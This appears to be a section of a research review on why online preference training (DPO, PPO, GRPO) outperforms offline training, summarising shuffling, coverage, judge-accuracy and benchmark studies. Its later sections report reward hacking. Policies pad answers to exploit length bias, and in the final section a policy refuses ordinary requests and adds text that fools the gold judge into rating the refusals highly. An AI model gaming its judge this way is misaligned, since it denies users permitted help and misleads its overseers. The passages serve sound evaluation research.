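### Does the online policy just see better data?

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations in the same setting as their main comparison. The first was coverage, the idea that an online policy learns from a wider range of responses than the stored pairs contain.

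Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, as a dataset for offline training. Training on it in the original order reproduces the online run, apart from small hardware differences, because the loss, starting model and data are the same. They then shuffled the dataset, which keeps every response and label but means the model no longer trains on each pair at the stage of the run that produced it. Offline training on the shuffled pairs did little better than training on the original gold-labelled pairs, and in most cases it remained well below online training.

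This is strong evidence that timing matters. Two policies saw identical responses with identical labels, and the one that saw them in order did better. The order needn't be exact, since light shuffling did no harm and heavier shuffling lowered performance. Consistent with this, Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing the responses every five steps kept nearly all of online DPO's gain.

The Chat Arena dataset was an exception. Its shuffled pairs brought offline training much closer to online training, so coverage may explain most of the gap there. Developers couldn't use this to avoid online training, because they would have to complete an online run to collect the pairs.

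Shuffling also moves some weak responses from early in the run to the end of training, so Tang and colleagues tested response quality separately. They used the final online policy to generate both responses in each pair, labelled the pairs with the gold judge, and trained an offline policy on them for 20,000 steps. The offline policy's win rate rose only slightly above the SFT model's and stayed far below the final online policy's.

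The IPO loss only trains a policy on which of two responses is better and doesn't train it to imitate good responses. If the SFT model would rarely write either response, the comparison may teach it little about the responses it does write.

A further experiment supports this reading. Tang and colleagues built datasets from different pairs of policies and had the gold judge label them all:

| Who wrote the two responses | Close to the SFT model? | Effect on offline training |
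|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Yes, both | Among the best |
| SFT model and online policy at step 800 | Yes, one | Among the best |
| Online policy at steps 800 and 4,000 | No | Worse |
| Online policy at step 4,000, twice | No | Worse |

The original responses count as close to the SFT model because it had trained on both responses in every pair. Which of the top two rows did better depended on the dataset. A large difference in quality between the two responses, as in the third row, didn't help by itself. Having at least one response from the SFT model helped most. Such pairs resemble what the policy writes at the start of training, which helps it improve early on. Online training keeps supplying pairs that resemble the policy's own responses as the policy changes.

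### Accuracy, loss and size

Online training may work because the proxy is a better judge than the offline policy. A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also be used to rank two responses, by comparing how likely each is relative to its likelihood under the SFT model. Tang and colleagues found that the proxy ranked about 70–90% of its training pairs correctly, while offline policies peaked at around 70%. The proxy was also more accurate on pairs from the online run, but its accuracy there fell as the online policy moved away from the original data. Tang and colleagues cite this drop as a partial cause of overoptimization.

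But among the offline policies, accuracy at ranking the stored pairs had little relation to the gold win rate. The online policies wrote better responses, yet they ranked the stored pairs no better than chance. Tang and colleagues conclude that ranking accuracy alone can't explain the gap.

The test compares the accuracy of different policies, not different proxies. A proxy that ranks new responses more accurately could therefore still give online training better labels, even if the policy never becomes a good judge. The comparison also favors the proxy, which evaluates both responses together, while the policy scores each one separately.

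The fourth explanation is that the gap comes from the contrastive loss, which rewards only the difference between two responses. Tang and colleagues replaced it with best-of-2 fine-tuning, which makes the winning response in each pair more likely. Online training kept its lead except on Chat Arena, where offline training did about as well or slightly better. This time, offline training on the shuffled online pairs roughly matched online training, so coverage explains the gap much better for best-of-2 than for IPO, probably because imitating a good response is useful whether or not the policy would have written it.

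Tang and colleagues also tried larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. For each method and size, they divided the 90th-percentile score by the online result at that size. As the policies grew, the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled pairs narrowed faster on two of three tasks, so coverage may matter more for large models.

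It's hard to extrapolate that trend to larger models because the bigger policies were trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, while the proxy stayed at 770 million parameters. Such a small proxy may have limited how much an 11-billion-parameter policy could learn. Tang and colleagues expect a larger proxy to widen the gap again.

### What offline training needs from its data

The shuffling test shows that timing matters but not why. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, offer a reason based on how each method controls drift. They measure coverage with the ratio

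C = max π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

taken over all prompts and responses, where the SFT model π₀ also supplies the stored responses. If the policy writes some response 1,000 times as often as the SFT model does, an error in that response's reward can matter 1,000 times as much as it did in the training data.

Song and colleagues distinguish two conditions. Global coverage limits C for every possible policy, so the SFT model must give every possible response a reasonable probability. Local coverage limits C only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the SFT model. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while local coverage is enough for online training with a reward model and a KL penalty.

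The online guarantee comes from a short argument. The policy could always stay at the SFT model and pay no penalty. If every reward lies between −R and R, moving away can raise the average reward by at most 2R, so the best policy never pays more than 2R in penalties:

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ 2R / τ

With R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the KL divergence can't exceed 20. The argument works because online training measures the penalty on the policy's own responses.

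DPO has no such safeguard. Suppose the SFT model writes responses A and B half the time each and never writes C. If A and B both have a reward of 0 and τ = 1, the ideal policy is the SFT model. Now suppose training makes A and B each 5% less likely. DPO's implied rewards for A and B are wrong by only about 0.05, and it still correctly scores them as equal. But the lost probability goes to C, so the policy writes C about 5% of the time. C could be nonsense, and the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model is now infinite.

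This is a stronger version of the problem from Nguyen and colleagues' analysis, because DPO fails here even though its implied rewards are nearly right on everything in the data. The KL divergence is infinite only because the SFT model's probability of writing C is exactly zero. If the SFT model wrote C once in 10³⁰ responses, the divergence would be only about 3.2. The practical worry is the 5% of responses that no label covers.

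The online guarantee is also weaker than it looks. With a KL divergence of 20, a policy can still write a response half the time when the SFT model would write it once in 10¹⁸ tries. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C can grow exponentially with the KL limit. Their theorem shows that online training has the better worst case, but it doesn't show how often that matters in practice.

They tested the idea with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). HyPO trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss, but it also samples new responses from the policy and uses them to compute a KL penalty. Nobody labels the new responses, so any improvement has to come from controlling drift. These are the results on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge:

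| Policy | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The gains are 4 and 6 points, averaged over three runs. The 4-point gain is uncertain because both methods varied by about 2.5 points between runs. Song and colleagues note that HyPO's win rate is still lower than PPO's in earlier work with a similar setup. Better control of drift therefore seems to explain some of the online advantage, but probably not all of it.

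Song and colleagues also explain a strange result from Tang and colleagues' experiments, in which training made even the winning stored responses less likely, especially offline. This can happen even when the policy is improving. For example, a policy might start with equal probabilities for three responses along a scale, with the second halfway between the first and the third. If the labels prefer the second response to the first, the policy may learn to move up the scale, and the probabilities could become 9%, 24% and 67%. The second response won its comparison but became less likely because the policy extrapolated to the third. That's what we want if the third response really is best, but if it's bad, the policy has made a serious mistake that won't show up in its loss.

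### When the policy or the reward model is too limited

So far, we have assumed that the networks can represent whatever they need to learn. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. It compares DPO with two-stage training, an idealized version of PPO with a fitted reward model, when a network can't represent the right answer but labels are unlimited and optimization is perfect.

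| What is too limited | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither | Two-stage training and DPO are equally good |
| The policy | Two-stage training is at least as good as DPO |
| The reward model | DPO is at least as good as two-stage training |
| Both, in the same way | Two-stage training equals offline DPO, and online DPO can beat both |
| Both, in different ways | Either can win |

For example, suppose the SFT model writes each of three responses, A, B and C, a third of the time. A and B both have a reward of 12, and C has a reward of 0. With a KL penalty of τ = 1, the best policy would split its responses between A and B and almost never write C.

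Now suppose the policy is limited so that C's log-probability always lies halfway between A's and B's, and neither A nor B can be more than about 55 times as likely as the other. The policy can't avoid C while keeping both A and B, but it can favor A and rarely write B. Two-stage training with a correct reward model produces a policy that writes A 87% of the time, B 2% and C 12%. This policy scores 9.9 after subtracting the KL penalty.

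DPO doesn't find this solution because it trains the policy to match every comparison. The preference for A over C pushes A up and B down, while the preference for B over C does the reverse. A and B should also tie, so the policy stays at one third each and scores 8.0. Online DPO gets stuck at the same point, even with a sampling rule designed to make it behave more like reward optimization, so fresh samples don't fix every weakness of the DPO loss.

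If we put the same limit on the reward model instead, the result reverses. The reward model has to score C halfway between A and B, and the best fit to the labels gives all three the same score, so two-stage training has nothing to learn from. DPO with an unrestricted policy can match the labels and almost never produce C.

When both models have the same limit, Shi and colleagues change the rewards to 24 for A, 12 for B and 0 for C. Offline DPO and two-stage training then both write A about 59% of the time, while online DPO reaches 87%. The limited policy can't rank A first without wrongly ranking C above B. The offline DPO loss keeps penalizing that mistake, but online DPO samples B less and less, so the comparison between B and C stops mattering.

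The example explains why fresh samples help, but it assumes that online DPO learns the true preferences between fresh responses. If the limited reward model labelled them instead, the policy could match its labels exactly by writing A 59% of the time, and online DPO would not push it further. The example therefore fits experiments with gold labels on new responses better than it fits Tang and colleagues' main comparison, in which a proxy supplied the labels.

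Shi and colleagues tested some of these predictions with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2-large. They limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last layers. Two-stage training did better with the limited policy and a perfect reward model, while DPO did better with the full policy and the limited reward model. The DPO runs were all online, so these results support the theory about model limits but don't measure the advantage of online over offline DPO.

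### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues argue that the advantage exists because recognizing a good summary is often easier than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from a limited number of labels, and online training then looks for a policy that scores well under that rule. Offline training has to find the policy directly, among many more candidates that fit the labels.

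Shi and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the reward depends on only k of d features. After n labels, a reward model that exploits this has an error of roughly k·log(d)/n, while DPO's error is roughly d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. DPO loses the sparse structure because the policy writes one token at a time. The choice of first token has to reflect the value of everything that could follow, which depends on the SFT model as well as the reward. The proof covers two-token responses and a fitting method that searches for sparse solutions. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't explicitly search for them, so the advantage in practice could be much smaller.

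Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries. Offline DPO and the reward model learned from the same human labels and started from the same SFT model. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. Online DPO beat offline DPO according to GPT-4o. After offline DPO, a round of online DPO improved the policy further, and it helped more than a second pass through the stored pairs.

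That extra round used the offline DPO policy instead of the SFT model as the reference for measuring drift. Ackermann and colleagues show that changing the reference can improve summaries without new labels or a better judge, so some of the gain may have come from that change.

Several other results bear on the explanation:

- **More prompts:** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed its win rate. If extra samples simply made optimization easier, this should have helped.
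- **Stored pairs from the SFT model:** When the SFT model wrote all the stored responses and GPT-4o labelled them, online DPO from the SFT model only matched offline DPO. A further online round after offline DPO still helped. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that stored pairs work best when they match the current policy.
- **Smaller reward models:** In best-of-n sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy worked almost as well as one of the same size. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't require much capacity.

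The most direct tests made judging about as hard as writing. In one, the policy wrote two-word summaries, and GPT-4o supplied the labels and judged the final results. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about 1 point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the policy's summary. To judge well, the reward model would have to predict the reference summary, and a policy that could predict it could write it. Online DPO gave no improvement, while another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

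Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so stored pairs cover them better, and Song and colleagues' theory also predicts a smaller gap in that case. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to judge summaries without access to the reference they are scored against, so its labels on new summaries may have been too poor to help.

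*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges one version of the argument, which claims that a DPO policy ranks responses less accurately than a separate reward model because it also has to learn to write them. The paper proves that a policy can learn to rank responses accurately without learning to write correct ones. To rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ, it never needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/τ), which is about 22,000 when δ = 1 and τ = 0.1. If the SFT model writes a correct answer once in 10²⁰ tries, the policy can rank the answers perfectly and still almost never write a correct one.

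They confirmed this by training Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The DPO-style model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it produced no correct routes.

Razin and colleagues think the real difference is that DPO-style judges rely too much on exact wording. Making one response more likely may not make a paraphrase of it more likely, and can even make it less likely. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, which can be similar for two paraphrases. In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models handled paraphrased and translated responses better. DPO-style judges did as well or better on math and code, which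 were different subjects from the training data.

This doesn't rule out Swamy and colleagues' broader idea, because learning to rank answers isn't the same as learning to write good ones. But it offers a simpler account of what the proxy adds. The labels may already show that a certain kind of answer is good, and a separate reward model can apply that information to the many new wordings that online training produces.

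### Which predictions about gold scores hold up?

Each explanation leads to a different prediction about when online training should improve the gold score.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs need to match the current policy | Frequent refreshing should close the gap | Well supported by shuffling and refreshing experiments |
| Offline training controls drift poorly | A KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses should close part of the gap | HyPO improves on DPO, but with GPT-4 as the judge |
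| Judging is easier than writing | The gap should vanish when both are equally hard | Two tests agree, but both have other explanations |
| The policy or reward model is too limited | Enlarging only the policy should shrink the online lead | The lead narrowed slowly in Tang and colleagues' tests |
| DPO relies too much on wording | Online training should help most when good responses use new wording | Razin and colleagues tested ranking, not the resulting policies |

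The evidence on the number of labels is harder to reconcile. Shi and colleagues' theory implies that a separate reward model should have its biggest advantage when labels are scarce. With 1,000 to 9,000 labelled pairs, they found that reward models ranked responses better than DPO policies, especially with fewer pairs. But when Swamy and colleagues reduced the number of labels, online DPO's lead stayed at about 10 to 12 points. Ackermann and colleagues found that DPO was ahead when labels were few, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

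One possible explanation is that a reward model can rank responses better than DPO and still not be good enough for a long PPO run. Learning a simpler rule would then improve ranking accuracy but not the gold score. Swamy and colleagues' single round of online DPO gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which may be why it kept its lead.

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the judge's quality on fresh responses also mattered. A small language model whose labels worked well for offline training did much worse as an online judge than a dedicated reward model. The paper suggests updating the judge as the policy changes. A more controlled test would train online policies against proxies of different accuracy, with the same gold labels and sampling schedule. Tang and colleagues used one proxy size, and Swamy and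 colleagues varied the reward model's size only for best-of-n sampling, so neither experiment shows how much of the gold lead depends on how well the proxy judges new responses.

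## Do human raters and independent benchmarks confirm the ranking?

Most of the gold judges so far have been reward models or language models, which may miss the same flaws as the judges used in training. Human raters and benchmarks with checkable answers provide more independent tests. Online DPO usually beats offline DPO on both, but the size of its lead depends heavily on who labelled the training data and what the evaluator measures. The results for PPO are much less clear.

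### Human raters prefer online DPO

The clearest human evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, whose policy was PaLM 2-XS, an extra-small version of a Google language model. PaLM 2-L, a much larger version, labelled the online policy's fresh responses. Three raters independently scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared policies by average score.

| Task and loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Online score | Offline score |
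|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 64% | 29% | 8% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Summaries, IPO | 65% | 31% | 4% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71% | 27% | 2% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpful dialogue, DPO | 59% | 21% | 20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmless dialogue, DPO | 60% | 36% | 4% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

The paper doesn't give the number of prompts, but the percentages suggest small samples. Those in the first row match 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses out of 91, and the other rows match totals between 54 and 99. Even so, 58 wins to 7 losses is far more lopsided than chance would produce, and so is the row with the narrowest margin, at about 58 to 20.

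The raters also compared summaries from four policies at once. They preferred online DPO's summary 58% of the time and offline DPO's 7%, with 26% ties. The other two policies used reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model. The one with a reward model trained on human labels won 6% of the time, and the one with a reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's labels won 3%. Both also trained online, so fresh samples can't fully explain online DPO's success.

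### How much of that lead comes from the labels?

In these comparisons the judge changed too, since the offline policies learned from human labels. Guo and colleagues also trained online DPO with smaller models as the judge, which gives some idea of how much the labels matter. These are online DPO's win rates against offline DPO on summaries, according to Gemini Pro:

| Judge for online training | Online DPO's win rate |
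|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS (same size as the policy) | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82.1% |

With the smallest judge, the online lead disappeared on this task. Human raters gave the online policy 3.41, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO trained on human labels. But for a larger policy, PaLM 2-S, on helpful dialogue, online DPO with labels from PaLM 2-XS beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons, and labels from PaLM 2-L raised that to 89%.

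The missing experiment is offline DPO on stored pairs labelled by PaLM 2-L (design C). Without it, we can't tell how much of the human raters' preference comes from fresh samples and how much from better labels.

Online DPO worked better with PaLM 2-L as the judge than with a reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's labels. Guo and colleagues found that the policy trained with the reward model won less than 30% of comparisons with the one PaLM 2-L judged directly, though it beat the reinforcement learning policy trained with the same reward model. They suggest that the fixed reward model became less reliable as the policy's responses changed.

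The raters probably did not simply favor the policy trained on human preferences, because that was the offline policy and they did not choose it.

### Human raters disagree about PPO

Few studies have used human raters to compare PPO and DPO, and two prominent ones got opposite results. Rafailov and colleagues trained the same GPT-J model with each method on Reddit summaries, and people preferred DPO's summaries over PPO's in 58% of comparisons. They had tuned DPO's drift penalty only a little, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

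Xu and colleagues found a preference for PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, with four people judging each pair:

| Comparison | PPO wins | Ties | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and offline DPO | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| PPO and iterative DPO | 38 | 29 | 33 |

If these are counts from 100 prompts, as in the paper's GPT-4 evaluation, the first lead is borderline statistically significant and the second could easily be due to chance. The two groups used different tasks, models and implementations of PPO, so their results don't contradict each other. Together, the results give no reason to expect people to prefer PPO in general.

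In Xu and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with human raters only about 60% of the time, but it gave PPO a 12-point lead over offline DPO, similar to the 16-point lead from the human raters. Similarly, in Guo and colleagues' summarization experiment, Gemini Pro matched human preferences on about 69% of stored pairs, but it gave online DPO a win rate of 82%, close to the 78% from human raters if we split ties evenly.

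An evaluator can be unreliable on single pairs and still rank two policies correctly, provided its mistakes don't consistently favor one of them.

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) also compares DPO with PPO using GPT-4 as the evaluator. On AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 6.37 after supervised fine-tuning, 6.68 after DPO and 6.75 after PPO. DPO's gain was about four fifths of PPO's. A 6-billion-parameter model scored 4.80 after DPO and 4.90 after PPO.

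### When longer answers win

Length is an obvious example of a consistent bias. Reward models, LLM evaluators and people often prefer longer answers, so a policy that learns to write more can score higher with all three. Some of that gain may be real, since a longer answer can contain more useful information, but a win rate doesn't separate the effect of useful text from that of padding.

Online DPO wrote significantly longer responses in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. To check whether length explained its lead, they sorted the summaries into six groups by length and compared the human scores. Online DPO scored higher than the other methods at similar lengths. This suggests that length doesn't fully explain the lead, but each group can contain summaries of different posts. For example, a policy that writes long summaries only for complicated posts would have harder posts in its long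 group.

For helpful dialogue, they also prompted the judge, PaLM 2-L, to favor short or very short answers, and trained a new online policy with each prompt.

| Policy | Approximate length | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, helpful | 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| Online DPO, helpful and short | 90 tokens | 3.72 |
| Online DPO, helpful and very short | 40 tokens | 3.26 |

Offline DPO scored 3.44 on this task. Online DPO's lead shrank from 0.64 to 0.28 when its answers were a quarter shorter, and at 40 tokens it trailed offline DPO by 0.18. The raters may have favored long answers too much, or the shorter answers may have left out things people wanted. The paper doesn't give the length of offline DPO's answers on this task, so it's unclear which row makes the fairest comparison.

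Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses got longer during online chat training as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward longer responses. To limit the effect on their results, they used the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which fits a statistical model to the evaluator's choices and estimates what the win rate would be if the policy's answers were as long as the baseline's. They don't report the uncorrected win rates, so we can't tell how much length would have added to the online lead.

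The correction also does not remove other biases that the reward model and the evaluator share. If both give higher scores to bulleted lists or a confident tone, online training can raise both scores without making the answers more useful. A policy can even learn to deceive a benchmark's judge.

Length was a problem even in the same group's math experiments, where a program judged the responses. The starting model's shorter responses were more likely to be correct. In an unstable online run, the policy learned to write extremely short responses, and its validation reward fell. Updating the KL reference along with the policy helped prevent this.

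### How often does the policy need refreshing?

Lanchantin and colleagues call training semi-online when the copy of the policy that writes responses is updated only every few steps. The table gives the full results of their chat runs on two benchmarks, with two evaluators for each. All the runs used the same reward model. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 |
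|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0 | 27.3 | 27.8 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 61.1 | 81.6 | 43.0 | 59.4 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | 58.5 | 78.7 | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 83.1 | 50.4 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 | 55.0 |

Refreshing every ten steps kept more than 90% of online DPO's lead over offline DPO in three of the four columns. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o, it kept only 39%, while refreshing every five steps kept 95%. A developer could therefore refresh every five to ten steps and lose little of the lead. Refreshing less often helps in practice because many machines can generate responses in parallel between refreshes.

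Online DPO scores well above offline DPO in all four columns, but the ranking of the two fully online methods depends on the evaluator. On Arena-Hard, online DPO scores 5 points higher than GRPO with GPT-4-1106 as the judge and 4 points lower with GPT-4o. The confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. A difference of this size may therefore reflect the evaluator's preferences, even when it is statistically significant.

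Refreshing every 100 steps was enough in math, but it made chat training too unstable with the settings used, possibly because the chat runs had only 1,000 prompts. That is enough for about 32 steps, so the policy would have gone through all of them three times between refreshes. The math runs drew on more than 250,000 problems.

But part of online DPO's math lead may come from its moving KL reference. The reference moved with the policy in the online and semi-online DPO runs but stayed fixed in the offline run, and Ackermann and colleagues found that moving the reference can improve summaries by itself.

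GRPO's results suggest that updating the reference model doesn't account for all of the online advantage. With a fixed reference, GRPO scored 58.1% on Math500, compared with 53.7% for offline DPO and 58.7% for online DPO. But GRPO also had a much weaker KL penalty, and it needed eight responses per prompt to reach that score. With four, it scored 55.7%, which is 2 points above offline DPO and within the noise.

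### PPO and DPO on eleven benchmarks

Benchmarks with right answers don't depend on an evaluator's tastes, but each covers only a small part of what preference training is supposed to improve. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested models on 11 benchmarks, most of which don't use an LLM evaluator. It trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on five preference datasets. For each dataset, DPO used the same labels as PPO's reward model, with at most 60,908 pairs.

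PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher than DPO's, a small but statistically significant lead. It varied a lot between skills and datasets. These are PPO's scores minus DPO's:

| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
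| Anthropic dialogue | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

(The overall column also includes factuality, where the average difference was −0.1.)

PPO's average leads over DPO in safety and coding come largely from DPO falling below the SFT model. Almost all of the safety lead comes from the Chatbot Arena data, which made both policies less safe than the SFT model. DPO's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3, and PPO's fell to 79.4. In coding, averaged over the five datasets, PPO scored 1.3 points above the SFT model and DPO scored 1.6 points below it, so DPO's decline accounts for more than half of PPO's lead.

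The Nectar dataset accounts for most of PPO's average lead over DPO in reasoning and most of its average deficit in truthfulness. When trained on Nectar, DPO gained 11.5 points in truthfulness over the SFT model but lost 6.1 in coding. PPO gained only 3.5 points in truthfulness but kept the SFT model's coding score. A benchmark suite that gave more weight to truthfulness would have ranked DPO first.

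PPO-trained models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems. This may explain their lead in reasoning, with little change in the models' knowledge, but the lead is still a real improvement for anyone who wants correct answers.

The instruction-following column shows the clearest disagreement between types of evaluator. It averages three benchmarks: two versions of AlpacaEval, which use an LLM evaluator, and IFEval, in which a program checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit. PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and also tended to do better on the older version. Since the three-benchmark average rose by only 0.1, PPO's IFEval score must have been at least about 3 points lower than DPO's. With longer PPO training, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while IFEval and GSM8K scores fell.

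### What a larger reward model added

The online lead could be small because the reward model was too weak. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested this by replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback labels.

The larger reward model was a better judge. When each reward model picked the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, the larger one raised average scores on the benchmarks that require long answers by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. Using the larger reward model in PPO improved the policy much less. GSM8K accuracy rose from 53% to 58%, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate barely moved, from 26.1% to 26.7%, and the overall average rose from 62.2 to 62.8. Offline DPO had raised the overall average from 56.8 to 61.0, which is 70% of the best PPO policy's gain.

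Another 70-billion-parameter reward model, trained on a broader mix of preference data, produced the policy with the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate, 31.6%. That policy scored 51.5% on GSM8K and 61.8 overall, lower than the policy trained with the small UltraFeedback reward model. AlpacaEval 2 and the overall score therefore rank the two policies in opposite order.

A later test with Llama 3 8B gave a similar ranking, with overall scores of 64.1 for DPO, 64.9 for PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 for PPO with the larger UltraFeedback one.

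### When the lead stays on the training task

A benchmark close to the training data can exaggerate an algorithm's importance. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models. The preference pairs for offline training came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's training problems. The online method was SGRPO, a variant of GRPO.

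With 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 49.1% for DPO. The standard deviation across three runs was about 0.6 points for each, so the gap is much larger than the variation between runs. But ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers scored 54.4%, so SGRPO beat the best offline method by only 3.6 points. With 0.5 billion parameters, SGRPO scored 32.5%, slightly below DPO's 34.0%.

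SGRPO lost its lead on other tests of the 1.5-billion-parameter models. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, it came fourth out of five methods, but all five scored within 0.54 points of each other. With 5,000 problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods. On three tests of general reasoning, SGRPO averaged 59.5% and the untrained model 59.3%.

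Formatting may explain part of the GSM8K lead. The benchmark's strict scoring accepts an answer only in the expected form. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% under this rule and 62.9% under a more flexible one. A method that teaches the right form can raise the strict score by many points without making the model better at math. Li argues that algorithm choice matters most on tasks like this. The study has no online runs at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the online lead returns in larger models.

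Training can also make a model worse at skills that its judge doesn't check. Lanchantin and colleagues measured the math accuracy of their online chat policy, which had trained only on the reward model's scores for chat:

| Model | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, starting model | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| Online DPO on chat | 62.8 | 50.4 | 35.0% |
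| Online DPO on math | 36.2 | 34.9 | 58.7% |
| Online DPO on both | 65.6 | 57.1 | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra training | 43.5 | 56.4 | 67.2% |

Chat training nearly doubled the AlpacaEval win rate but lowered math accuracy by 12 points. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter one by 19 points on AlpacaEval but solved about half as many math problems, so it's hard to believe it was the better assistant overall.

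Training on both tasks, with the reward model scoring chat responses and a program checking math answers, avoided the loss in math performance. The offline chat policy has no published math score, so it's unknown whether online training reduced math performance more than offline training did.

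## Can the gold judge be fooled too?

A small gap between proxy and gold scores is reassuring only if the gold judge accurately scores the responses that training produces. Those responses can differ greatly from the ones used to test the judge. In at least one experiment, the gold judge badly misjudged them, and its scores did not reveal the error.

### Both scores rose, but the responses were useless

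*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed the design of Gao and colleagues with much newer models. Its gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons at length before scoring a response from 0 to 9. The proxy judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 examples scored by the gold judge.

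Some of these proxies were non-reasoning judges, which give a score directly. The others were reasoning judges, which were trained first to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and then to match its scores. Each proxy then supplied the reward for training a policy with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. During training, both the proxy and the gold judge scored them on 1,000 held-out prompts.

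With the non-reasoning judges, the proxy score of most policies reached the maximum of 9 while the gold score collapsed. Larger proxies delayed the gold score's collapse and raised its peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter one didn't prevent the collapse. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tried with that judge.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both scores rose. The gold score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues also read the responses and found a failure that the scores didn't show. In more than 100 outputs that they checked, the Llama policy refused an ordinary request and added text that led the judge to treat the refusal as correct.

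The gold judge already had instructions to give very low scores to responses crafted to get high ones, because early runs had produced such responses. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular trick, but gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores to responses that used it.

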